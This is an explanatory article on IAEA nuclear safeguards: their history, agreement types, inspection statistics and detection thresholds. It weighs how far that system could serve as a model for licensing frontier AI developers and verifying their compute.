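# IAEA safeguards as a model for inspecting and licensing many AI developers

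## What nuclear safeguards are and why they are proposed as a model for AI

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses to verify that states do not use civilian nuclear material and facilities to make weapons. The agency's inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, compare the results with the accounts that governments submit, seal containers, run surveillance cameras and take samples for analysis. Writing in *Viewpoint*, Madden (2026), a safeguards evaluator at the agency, counted 192 states in which it does this work. Since 2023, some AI executives, former officials and researchers have pointed to the IAEA, or to nuclear governance more broadly, as a precedent for controlling advanced artificial intelligence internationally. Others have replied that the comparison is misleading.

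### Why the material matters more than the design

A nuclear weapon works by fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and these split further nuclei. If enough suitable material is close together, the reaction grows into an explosion in about a millionth of a second. States have built their arsenals from two such materials, plutonium and uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235, and neither occurs in nature in usable form. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction.

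Designing a crude nuclear bomb is easier than getting the material for it. The United States dropped its first uranium weapon on Hiroshima without having tested the design. Getting the material takes large industrial plants and usually years. Even a state with excellent physicists cannot build a bomb without it, and one that has enough is close to having a bomb. The material is also suited to control because inspectors can weigh it and identify it by its radiation, and nobody can copy it.

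The plants that produce nuclear material for weapons also serve power stations. Enrichment, the first of the two routes, raises the share of uranium-235. This isotope is chemically almost identical to the more common uranium-238, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators connect hundreds or thousands in a cascade, each passing slightly richer gas to the next. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent and weapons use roughly 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce both.

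A state that has enriched uranium to 4 per cent for ordinary reactor fuel has already done about three quarters of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, which is weapon-grade. At 20 per cent, it has done more than nine tenths. Most of the effort goes into removing uranium-238 at the beginning, when there is the most to remove. Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. In a plant that leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, producing a kilogram of 4 per cent fuel takes about 5.3 units, and producing a kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 193. About 143 of those 193 units go into making the roughly 27 kilograms of 4 per cent uranium needed as feed, assuming the leftovers, which are at roughly natural concentration, are returned to the start of the process.

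The other route to weapons material is through plutonium made in reactors. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and decays within days into plutonium-239, so every uranium-fuelled power reactor makes plutonium, whatever its operator intends. Spent fuel contains about 1 per cent plutonium, mixed with fission products so radioactive that nobody can handle the fuel without heavy shielding. A reprocessing plant chops up the fuel, dissolves it in acid and chemically extracts the plutonium and leftover uranium. France does this commercially and puts the plutonium into fresh reactor fuel, but the separated plutonium could also be used in a weapon.

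A ban on weapons technology would therefore also rule out much of the civilian nuclear industry. Governments mostly chose to allow the technology and inspect how states use it.

### How the system grew

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations in December 1953, and the IAEA was founded in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and check that they stayed peaceful. Its early safeguards covered only particular items. If one country sold another a reactor, the agency might inspect that reactor and its fuel, but the buyer could build a second reactor that nobody inspected.

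The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, replaced this patchwork for most of the world. Non-nuclear-weapon states promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, the treaty acknowledged their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and, from 1992, France and China) promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty did not require those five to accept the same inspections.

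To put the promise into practice, the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states that oversees the agency's work, approved a model treaty text in 1971, published as INFCIRC/153. Agreements based on this text are called comprehensive safeguards agreements. They cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, and the state must declare that material so that inspectors can check it. A simplified version for states with little or no nuclear material followed in 1974, called the small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the routine obligations.

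Inspectors under these agreements spent most of their effort on what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement in force, the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997 (INFCIRC/540). A state that adopts the protocol gives the agency more information, for instance about its uranium mines and manufacture of centrifuge parts, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. The agency can press states to adopt it, but the NPT does not require them to.

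### How much the agency inspects, and how much it can vouch for

In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to the agency's summary of its yearly Safeguards Statement. The conclusions it could draw for the year depended heavily on the agreements each state had accepted.

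| Agreement in force, 2024 | States | The agency's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities; evaluation of possible undeclared activities continuing |
| Comprehensive agreement, no Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
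| Comprehensive agreement with a small quantities protocol on the original 1974 text | 15 | None |
| Agreement on specific items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer agreement (the five nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |

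The first row matters most for anyone who wants to copy the system, because its finding, the broader conclusion, is the only one that covers material a state might have hidden. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and 75 of them received the broader conclusion, about two fifths of all states under safeguards. (One of the 137 is among the fifteen states in the fourth row.) Not receiving it does not make a state a suspect. The fifteen states in the fourth row, for instance, qualified for their simplified protocol because they had little or no nuclear material. The agency draws no conclusion about them because the protocol's old text gives it too few means of checking, a weakness the Board recognised in 2005. So although about 190 states are under common inspection, inspectors cannot vouch for all of them.

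The figures for 2025 are similar. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's own totals: nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in service, more than 2,800 commercial satellite images bought and over 24,000 seals verified. In a statement to the Board in June, the EU (2026) again put the number of broader conclusions at 75, with evaluation unfinished in 63 other states that had both instruments.

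States can also lose assurances they once had. Ukraine again went without the broader conclusion in 2025 because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from verifying some of the material it had declared, although the EU said the agency saw no sign of a proliferation concern. Iran's case is more serious. *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, records that the agency could draw no conclusion about previously declared material at key Iranian facilities, including the country's stock of highly enriched uranium, which is exactly the kind of material safeguards exist to monitor.

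### What would take the place of uranium

The proposals for AI concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Most of these companies are in the United States and China. Training such a model uses thousands of specialised chips in one or more large data centres, often for months. The result is a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

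*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* calls chips "the fundamental substrate of AI development" and treats tracking them as the starting point for verification. An ideal agreement might let a developer proceed only after an international body had approved a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. But AI safety is not yet understood well enough to say what such a case must contain, so the paper settles for limits on pre-training compute, the amount of processing used in the first and usually largest phase of training. Nuclear inspectors also rely on a stand-in, counting plutonium because they cannot inspect intentions. Plutonium, however, is a necessary ingredient of the forbidden weapon, whereas the link between the amount of compute and a dangerous model is looser and shifts as training methods improve.

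In rough outline, licensing several developers under common rules would require governments to agree that nobody may develop frontier AI without permission. A company or state body that wanted permission would apply to its national authority, declare its data centres and chips, and accept the same limits as its competitors in other countries. An international AI inspectorate would then check the declarations. No such licence or inspectorate exists. Rival laboratories would go on building AI, much as many states go on running reactors, so the idea differs from both a moratorium and a single joint project.

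### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did the most to popularize the comparison. In May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models, and cited the IAEA as evidence that countries had done something comparable before. Later that month, *Governance of superintelligence*, a post by Altman and two OpenAI colleagues, proposed that any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute should answer to an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits.

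People outside the companies have since appealed to nuclear precedent too. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) wrote in September, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, that humanity has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland. Ahmet Üzümcü spent eight years leading the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the chemical weapons treaty.

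The best-known rejections of the IAEA model for AI are Ian Stewart's *Why the IAEA Model May Not Be Best for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in June 2023, *The Nuclear Governance Model Won't Work for AI*, published the same month by the London policy institute Chatham House, and Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's later *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) attributes such rejections to general differences in technology, enforceability and the role of states.

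These differences are not equally damaging. The difference in technology is real, but it matters much more for model weights than for chips. An inspector who measures all the plutonium in a store knows how much is there, and none of it can be anywhere else at the same time, whereas finding a file of weights on a server does not show how many copies exist. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship and plug in, so they resemble nuclear equipment fairly well, though, being machines, they are more like centrifuges than uranium.

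The objection that AI safeguards would be hard to enforce applies equally to nuclear safeguards. The IAEA cannot force a government to admit inspectors. It can report the refusal to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members may veto a response. Private ownership alone does not invalidate the comparison either. Nuclear agreements bind governments, while private companies build most frontier AI, but private companies also run many nuclear power plants. Their governments license them, keep the national accounts of nuclear material and answer to the IAEA on their behalf.

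Some of the research on AI agreements takes a middle position. In Lawfare, Akash Wasil considered whether an "IAEA for AI" is desirable by reviewing cases, including Iran, in which the IAEA and the OPCW met resistance. Wasil concluded that such bodies perform an important function but have limits that planners should understand first. *Verification methods for international AI agreements (2024)* uses the IAEA as one of five case studies and provides a useful contrast with the Biological Weapons Convention. Parties to that treaty meet to review scientific developments and consult one another about suspected breaches, but they have no formal inspections. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme despite the treaty, and the outside world learned of it from defectors. This is good evidence against relying on what states report about themselves, but it does not show that nuclear-style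 inspections would catch a hidden AI project, which sceptics doubt.

Harack (2025) is more hopeful. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes workable ways to verify several kinds of AI agreement, except for detailed rules on mobile AI-enabled devices such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe. Harack also writes that governments can reduce the difficulty, since research and policy decisions now could make later verification cheaper and less of a threat to security.

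### Taking the IAEA apart tool by tool

In a paper written during a fellowship on AI, Krawec takes no side on whether there should be an "IAEA for AI". Krawec criticizes supporters and opponents for arguing about the agency as a whole, when in practice it is a collection of separate procedures, some unrelated to radioactivity. The paper lists 24 tools that the IAEA's Department of Safeguards uses to evaluate states and looks for an AI counterpart to each.

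The tools provide three streams of information: the state's own reports, what the agency gathers through inspections and other field work, and material from open sources, the agency's databases and governments that volunteer information about each other. Analysts compare the streams roughly once a year for each state. Krawec regards this cross-checking as what makes the agency effective, because a false declaration has to agree with evidence that the state did not supply to go undetected.

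For each tool, Krawec asked what the equivalent would be for model development and for compute. He then assessed the feasibility of each equivalent by asking how technically complex it would be, whether it would need cooperation between countries or one actor could build it alone, who would be willing and able to run it, and whether it could start within about a year or would take several years or even decades. Three examples illustrate the ratings.

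An open-source database ranks highest. The IAEA's version searches the web for a list of nuclear keywords, collects news, official publications, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, and tags them by country and facility. Analysts responsible for particular countries then confirm or discard the entries. A version for AI could collect model releases, patents, company disclosures and hardware shipping records. Anyone with funding could build it without permission from a government or a developer.

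Some states voluntarily tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about their trade in uranium ore concentrate, or report monthly or quarterly when the rules ask for a yearly declaration. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. They could also publish incident reports, specific results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or announcements that they are taking part in outside audits. Krawec gives voluntary reporting only a medium rating because it lasts only as long as companies are willing, though the threat of legislation might help keep them willing.

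The lowest-ranked measure is the physical inventory listing, which for the IAEA is an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a site, with its type, quantity, form and exact location. The AI equivalent would be a confidential inventory of a data centre's hardware, including chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec finds the idea "conceptually sound" but rates it low because it needs a central body with the power to demand the list, and none exists. For the near term, Krawec recommends the database, pressure for fuller system cards, and an international research initiative on verification, perhaps inside an existing organisation such as the OECD.

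These ratings measure how soon somebody could start using each tool, not how well it works, so a tool that needs nobody's consent scores well. Ranking the same three tools by the assurance they provide would nearly reverse the order. In nuclear safeguards, inspectors visit sites to check the declared inventory, and open sources are supplementary. The hardware inventory also rates low partly because no authority exists to oversee it, and a licensing regime would by definition create one. The hard part would then be the technical problem of telling whether the inventory was complete and what the machines on it had been computing.

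## Choosing who makes the promise and who is inspected

The IAEA does not issue licenses. A company that wants to open a nuclear power station applies to its own government, which has promised to keep the country's nuclear material out of weapons. To check whether the government's declarations are true, IAEA inspectors enter the company's buildings. Anyone designing an AI inspectorate likewise has to choose both who makes the promise and who is inspected.

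### A fuel delivery, from the power station to Vienna

The IAEA's founding Statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), allows the agency to apply safeguards "at the request of a State" and requires it to respect states' sovereign rights. A comprehensive agreement turns that request into a standing obligation. The model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), applies this obligation to peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. The state must also run a national system to account for its nuclear material. The agency must make full use of this system, but it also takes its own measurements because a government secretly building a bomb would control the system's records.

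National law passes the obligation on to companies. Canada's regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), may not issue a licence unless it believes the applicant will do what Canada's international commitments require. Its *REGDOC-2.13.1, Safeguards and Nuclear Material Accountancy* sets out the duties, which bind existing operators once the CNSC has written them into their licences. Operators must admit IAEA inspectors and may not break a safeguards seal unless the CNSC asks them to. CNSC staff try to attend every IAEA inspection, both to check on the operator and to make sure the IAEA keeps to its agreement with Canada. In Japan, the Nuclear Regulation Authority issues licences and collects information for the IAEA, while the NMCC, a designated technical body, processes the data and carries out national inspections.

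Suppose a power station receives fresh fuel on 10 March. The operator records the date, the identity of each batch, and the amount and origin of the uranium, and reports this to the state authority. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the authority should check that the report is correct and complete and put it into the agreed format before sending it to the IAEA. The report is due 30 days after the end of the month in which the change occurred, in this case 30 April. A short note explains the delivery and describes the station's plans, particularly when it will next take stock of its material. After the station takes stock, the authority has 30 days to send the resulting balance. Twice a year, the IAEA sends the state a statement of what the books should show.

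Inspectors later compare the reports with the records at the power station and check the fuel itself. In Canada, they can also see the original measurement data, which the operator may never have sent to the regulator. If something does not match, the agency asks the government for an explanation, and the government deals with the company.

The IAEA goes through the government, even though the operator has the fuel, because a company can only make promises about its own conduct. It cannot promise that the army is not enriching uranium somewhere else. The government also has courts and police to make operators comply, which the agency lacks. Even Euratom, the European nuclear body with direct powers over operators, has those powers because its member states granted them by treaty.

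### Three kinds of agreement

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they have item-specific agreements rather than comprehensive ones. This older kind of agreement covers only listed material, equipment and facilities. The agency does not inspect the rest of each country's nuclear programme, which may include weapons production. But the rules for listed items are stricter than in a comprehensive agreement, because they forbid any military use and not only nuclear explosives.

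The voluntary offer agreement arose from a dispute over fairness. According to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected in 1967 to a draft of the NPT that required inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. They feared that their nuclear industries would bear costs and risk commercial secrets while their American competitors did not. President Lyndon Johnson responded that December by offering to open American nuclear activities to IAEA inspection, except those with direct national security significance. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980, and the other four nuclear-weapon states also made offers. The UK Government (2018) stated in the preamble to its current agreement that it had always wished "to encourage widespread adherence to the Treaty".

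Under a voluntary offer, each of the five states that may legally possess nuclear weapons lists facilities, and the IAEA selects a few to inspect. In 2024 it applied safeguards at 10 selected facilities across the five states, the same number as in 2023, according to a summary by Japan's nuclear research agency, JAEA. These states have more than half of the world's power reactors. The agency has little reason to spend more of its budget there, because these states do not need to secretly divert material from their power stations to make weapons. Their agreements also allow them to withdraw material from safeguards. Voluntary offers therefore provide some equality of treatment and practice for inspectors, but very little assurance.

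The consequences are visible in the figures for plutonium. Some governments publish yearly declarations of the civilian plutonium they have separated from spent fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* puts the total at the end of 2024 at about 379 tonnes, of which only about 146 tonnes were under IAEA or Euratom safeguards. The other 232 tonnes were not, although their owners have accepted various obligations not to put them to military use. This material appears to be in the United States, Russia and Britain, because the 49.4 tonnes declared by the United States, the 66.1 by Russia and the 116.8 that Britain declared as its own add up to 232.

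The safeguarded part is also mostly in nuclear-weapon states. France holds 113.7 tonnes of separated plutonium, and Britain stores another 24.1 tonnes for foreign owners. Japan has 8.6 tonnes on its own territory, and Germany, Belgium and Switzerland have almost none. So only about 2 per cent of the declared separated plutonium is in countries that have to accept comprehensive safeguards. These countries have much more plutonium in spent fuel, which is harder to use. The label "civilian" is imprecise, since the panel believes most of the American stock is still in the form of weapon components. China last reported 40.9 kilograms for the end of 2016, and by March 2026 it had filed nothing for later years.

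### Taking material out of inspection for submarines

Even a state with a comprehensive agreement can take nuclear material out of safeguards for military use, as long as the material is not used in an explosive. The usual example is fuel for a naval reactor. The NPT does not prohibit nuclear propulsion, but navies do not want foreign inspectors measuring the fuel. Some naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium, so the exempted material could be suitable for a bomb. The exemption for naval fuel matters in practice for Australia and Brazil, which have no nuclear weapons but plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines.

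Under paragraph 14 of the model agreement, a state that wants to use nuclear material without safeguards in a non-explosive military activity must tell the agency about the activity. It must also confirm that the activity does not break any separate promise to use the material only peacefully, and undertake not to make nuclear explosives with the material while safeguards are off. The state and the agency agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency must agree to these arrangements, but only on matters such as timing and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or learn classified details about it.

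Governments would almost certainly want a similar exemption for military AI, and part of this procedure would be easy to copy. A state could declare how many chips it was moving into a classified data centre, and for how long. But the risk would be greater than with a submarine. To make a bomb from naval fuel, a state would have to remove the fuel and process it elsewhere, whereas chips in a classified data centre could train a forbidden model without being moved. Returning the chips afterwards would not undo the training. An exemption for AI would need a limit on the number of chips, low enough that the data centre could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and inspectors would have difficulty checking that limit from outside.

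### Inspecting companies or certifying governments

An AI inspectorate could in theory bind developers directly instead of going through governments, since there are few of them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that international rules could focus on the five to ten biggest companies, because few others could afford the training runs. A handful of contracts might take less time to negotiate than a treaty. They could also cover details that would be hard to specify in a treaty, such as what an inspector may read on a company's servers.

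A company that signed a contract to admit inspectors could not do so against its government's wishes. Export controls or secrecy laws could stop it from sharing information the inspectors needed. The company also could not make promises for a state laboratory or for a rival that had refused to sign, and it might drop its own promise once keeping it became expensive. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six governance arrangements against six criteria from political theory and rated the voluntary commitments of AI laboratories as failing four of them. The commitments failed on accountability because no outside body could object or impose consequences when a company weakened its own policy. Rost rated the nuclear system "strong" on accountability and on its division of authority between the agency and national governments. These are one author's ratings, and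 they differ partly because the nuclear system rests on a treaty while the AI commitments are voluntary, but that difference is also the one that matters when choosing who should make the promise.

At the other extreme, an international body could deal only with governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not individual companies or AI projects. Governments would license and supervise their own developers, and the organisation would judge whether each government's rules and oversight met the international standard.

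The proposal borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments oversee aviation and leaves them to supervise their own airlines. Another model is the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' controls on money laundering and publishes lists of those that fall short. The task force cannot fine anybody, but its lists have consequences because banks treat business with the listed countries more cautiously. For AI, *International Governance of Civilian AI* suggests that states ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. To be certified, a government might have to enforce both rules against others.

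Certifying a country's regulator is far less intrusive than inspecting companies. An auditor could read the country's laws, interview the regulator's staff, and review how the regulator had handled earlier violations, all without seeing a company's code. But the audit would show only whether the regulator appeared competent, and the regulator would still have to find out what developers were doing.

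The aviation comparison also has a weakness. A government has its own reasons to supervise airlines well, because its own passengers are at risk if it doesn't. But it might gain an economic or military advantage by neglecting to supervise its leading AI developer, while people in other countries bore part of the risk. That is closer to the situation in nuclear safeguards, where inspectors have to consider that the government and the operator may be cheating together. A certificate that relied entirely on the national regulator would be weakest in that case.

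The IAEA's arrangement lies between these extremes, since a government makes the promise but international inspectors visit the plant. Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would work similarly. National regulators would set and enforce rules for developers, and the agency would harmonise the rules, monitor companies and large data centres, and perhaps inspect them itself. Belfield thinks this differs from jurisdictional certification only in degree. An organisation could begin by certifying national regulators and later visit a sample of data centres to check whether those regulators had told the truth.

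Any arrangement based on governments also has to settle which government is responsible. With uranium this is fairly simple, because the material is in one place and responsibility passes to the receiving state when it crosses a border. An AI company may be headquartered in one country and train a model on rented chips in another, with engineers logging in from a third. Assigning responsibility by headquarters alone would miss foreign companies using local data centres, and assigning it by chip location alone would let a developer move its work to whichever country inspected least. The comprehensive agreement's wording, which covers territory, jurisdiction and control, would be a reasonable starting point. Two governments would then often have to report the same training run, and an inspectorate could compare their reports.

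### The problem of the United States and China

The United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers, are both exempt from comprehensive safeguards as nuclear-weapon states. An AI agreement that copied this exemption would miss most of what it was supposed to inspect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in AI chip clusters and China about 15 per cent, which leaves roughly a tenth in countries that would be inspected.

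The NPT was meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and it could do much of that without inspecting the five that had already tested them. An agreement on frontier AI would have to restrain the leading countries, so its success would depend on inspecting them, and exempting them would do more damage than the nuclear exemption did.

One reply is that great powers have accepted equal inspection elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes no exception for them, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants in the United States and China. This example is encouraging, but a law Congress passed in 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection if it might threaten national security. Officials who regard frontier AI as a strategic asset could use such a clause for almost any important data centre, much as the exclusion for "national security significance" in Johnson's offer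 kept the IAEA out of the American weapons complex.

The small number of selected facilities also reflects how little the agency chose to inspect in countries where inspection could reveal little of importance. It does not show that the five governments would have refused more visits. An AI agreement would give them a better reason to accept inspection. In 1968 the United States gained little from letting inspectors into its own reactors, because the countries asking for equality had no bombs to reveal in return. With AI, each of the two leading countries wants to know what the other is building. Belfield argues that governments will want assurance that others are not undercutting the common standard, and that the main states already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could endanger national security.

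I find no such agreement on inspection, however.

A government commits to much less by recognising a danger than by admitting foreign inspectors to its most valuable data centres. The two countries would also judge each other's honesty from unequal positions, since the one with more chips would have more to reveal and perhaps more to lose.

### What could replace reactors and fuel

States accepted nuclear safeguards partly because they wanted nuclear technology. Article III.2 of the NPT, quoted in a working paper for the NPT Review Conference (2000), forbids members from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. The IAEA also helps its members with research, training and power projects. A government that refused inspection would therefore risk losing both suppliers and assistance.

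The closest substitute is access to advanced chips. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import them only if the international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Governments could do something similar at home by barring unlicensed developers from accumulating large numbers of chips. Suppliers might find chip controls easier to enforce than nuclear export rules because fewer companies are involved. By Belfield's count, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 each.

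However, chips give a supplier less lasting leverage than fuel does. A power station needs new fuel every year or two, so a supplier can respond to a violation by withholding the next delivery. A country that already has its chips can keep using them for years, so threatening to withhold more works only while it wants newer ones. Belfield's plan also assumes that progress will continue to depend on huge, concentrated training runs, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the plan.

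For countries with few chips, the offer could still be attractive. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors used for AI. An international body could offer these countries computing time and technical training along with chips, as the IAEA offers nuclear assistance. But they can also download open-weight models, which are published for anyone to run, an alternative that nuclear newcomers did not have. A government that only wants to use AI may see no reason to accept inspection in return for the means to train it. Smuggling weakens the incentive too. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months before American prosecutors broke it up in 2025.

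Developers might also want a licence for more ordinary commercial reasons. A company that sells in many countries would rather satisfy one set of tests than a dozen slightly different ones, and if countries banned imports of uncertified AI, it would need the licence to sell abroad. The threat of such a ban would be credible against a small country but much less so against the United States, because other countries would have to give up American software and the many products made with it.

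Chips would not persuade the United States to join either, because it already controls much of their supply. China might join if the United States relaxed its export controls in return for inspection, but the United States would then lose an advantage in computing power that it has worked to preserve. In exchange, it could gain reliable knowledge of Chinese training runs, though China would be unlikely to provide that without equal access to American data centres.

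## Setting the quantity and the time that inspection must detect

Once governments have settled who must admit inspectors, they have to decide how large a violation inspectors should be able to detect, and how soon. Inspectors can't verify that no material at all has been diverted, because no instrument would detect a missing gram of plutonium in a plant that handles tonnes of it. The 1971 model agreement sets a narrower aim, the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. It doesn't define "timely" or "significant".

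The numbers came in 1977 from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of experts that advises the IAEA. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that the panel offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. An IAEA booklet from the early 1980s also called them provisional and admitted that such values "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms". The choice also depended on policy. The quantities have not changed since.

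### Eight kilograms of plutonium

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that the agency cannot rule out being enough to make a nuclear explosive. The quantities below are from the IAEA's 2022 glossary. The timeliness goals, the target times for detecting the diversion of one significant quantity, are from its 2001 glossary.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
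|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three months in irradiated fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | One month, or three months in irradiated fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three months in irradiated fuel |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | One year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | One year |

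The agency cites a 1967 United Nations report for its plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures. These figures include the material that a manufacturer would unavoidably lose during production, so they are larger than the critical mass, the minimum amount that sustains a chain reaction.

A significant quantity is the amount of nuclear material that could go missing before inspectors have failed at their job. It does not limit what a state may own. Japan has more than a thousand significant quantities of separated plutonium and breaks no rule by having it.

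### One month to notice

The agency based its timeliness goals on conversion times, which are estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimates range from seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium, with spent fuel at one to three months. They assume the state has already built its workshops, tested its methods and made the rest of the bomb.

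For metal, the one-month goal is longer than the conversion time. In the early 1980s the agency aimed to detect a loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within two to three weeks, but it later settled on a month. A full inventory requires the operator to stop production and clean out the equipment, which often takes more than ten days, so a plant that took inventory as often as the conversion time suggests would have no time left for production. Cochran calls the gap between the goal and the conversion time puzzling, and argues that even a prompt alarm would leave too little time for diplomacy, because the agency's staff must report to the Board and the Board to the Security Council. This is a serious weakness if governments expect safeguards to stop a bomb that is already under way. It matters less for deterrence, which can work as long as a government expects to be found out.

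The IAEA's dealings with Iran in 2025 show what the goal is for. By the agency's estimate, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when Israel attacked its nuclear facilities in June and inspections stopped. That much uranium contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that on 30 July the agency reminded Iran of the one-month goal and told it that verification was overdue. By November inspectors had still not seen the material. Missing the goal did not show that Iran had diverted anything, but it gave the agency a standard for calling the lack of inspection serious without accusing Iran of making a bomb.

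The agency also has to set a target for its chance of detecting a diversion. In the early 1980s it aimed for 90 to 95 per cent, and the 2001 glossary lists two settings, 90 per cent ("high") and 20 per cent ("low"). When it decides how many items to measure, it usually accepts a false-alarm risk of 5 per cent or less. These percentages are policy choices, since a better chance of detection takes more inspectors and interrupts more plants. Even 20 per cent might deter a government with a lot to lose. If a state took material on five occasions, each with an independent one-in-five chance of detection, the chance of it being caught at least once would be about two in three. But the agency could calculate such odds only for its measurements. According to the early booklet, there was no satisfactory way to work out how much cameras and seals added.

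### The dispute over the eight kilograms

In August 1994, after German authorities seized smuggled nuclear material, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to cut its quantities about eightfold, to 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Writing for the group in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium*, Cochran and Paine (1995) argued that the official values ignored decades of progress in weapon design. They also argued that the threshold should be well below the amount needed for one bomb, because a state can take material from several places. The physicist Richard Garwin, a long-standing government adviser, favoured an intermediate value of 4 kilograms of plutonium or somewhat less.

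The agency hardly defended the physics behind its estimates. Its spokesman, David Kyd, told the Wall Street Journal that the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high, but that member states set the benchmarks. Kyd said a lower threshold could easily double the $68 million a year that the agency then spent on inspecting facilities. In the formal reply, the head of the safeguards department wrote that repeated reviews of the mass and composition of the material, access to weapons technology and the cost of safeguards had not shown enough reason for a change. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, including one below 8 kilograms.

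An example from Cochran and Paine shows why cost weighed so heavily. In a small fuel plant, about 15 kilograms of plutonium a year might stay in the machinery, where the operator can measure it only to within 10 per cent. The uncertainty approaches 8 kilograms after five years. If the threshold were 1 kilogram, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and the agency would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out.

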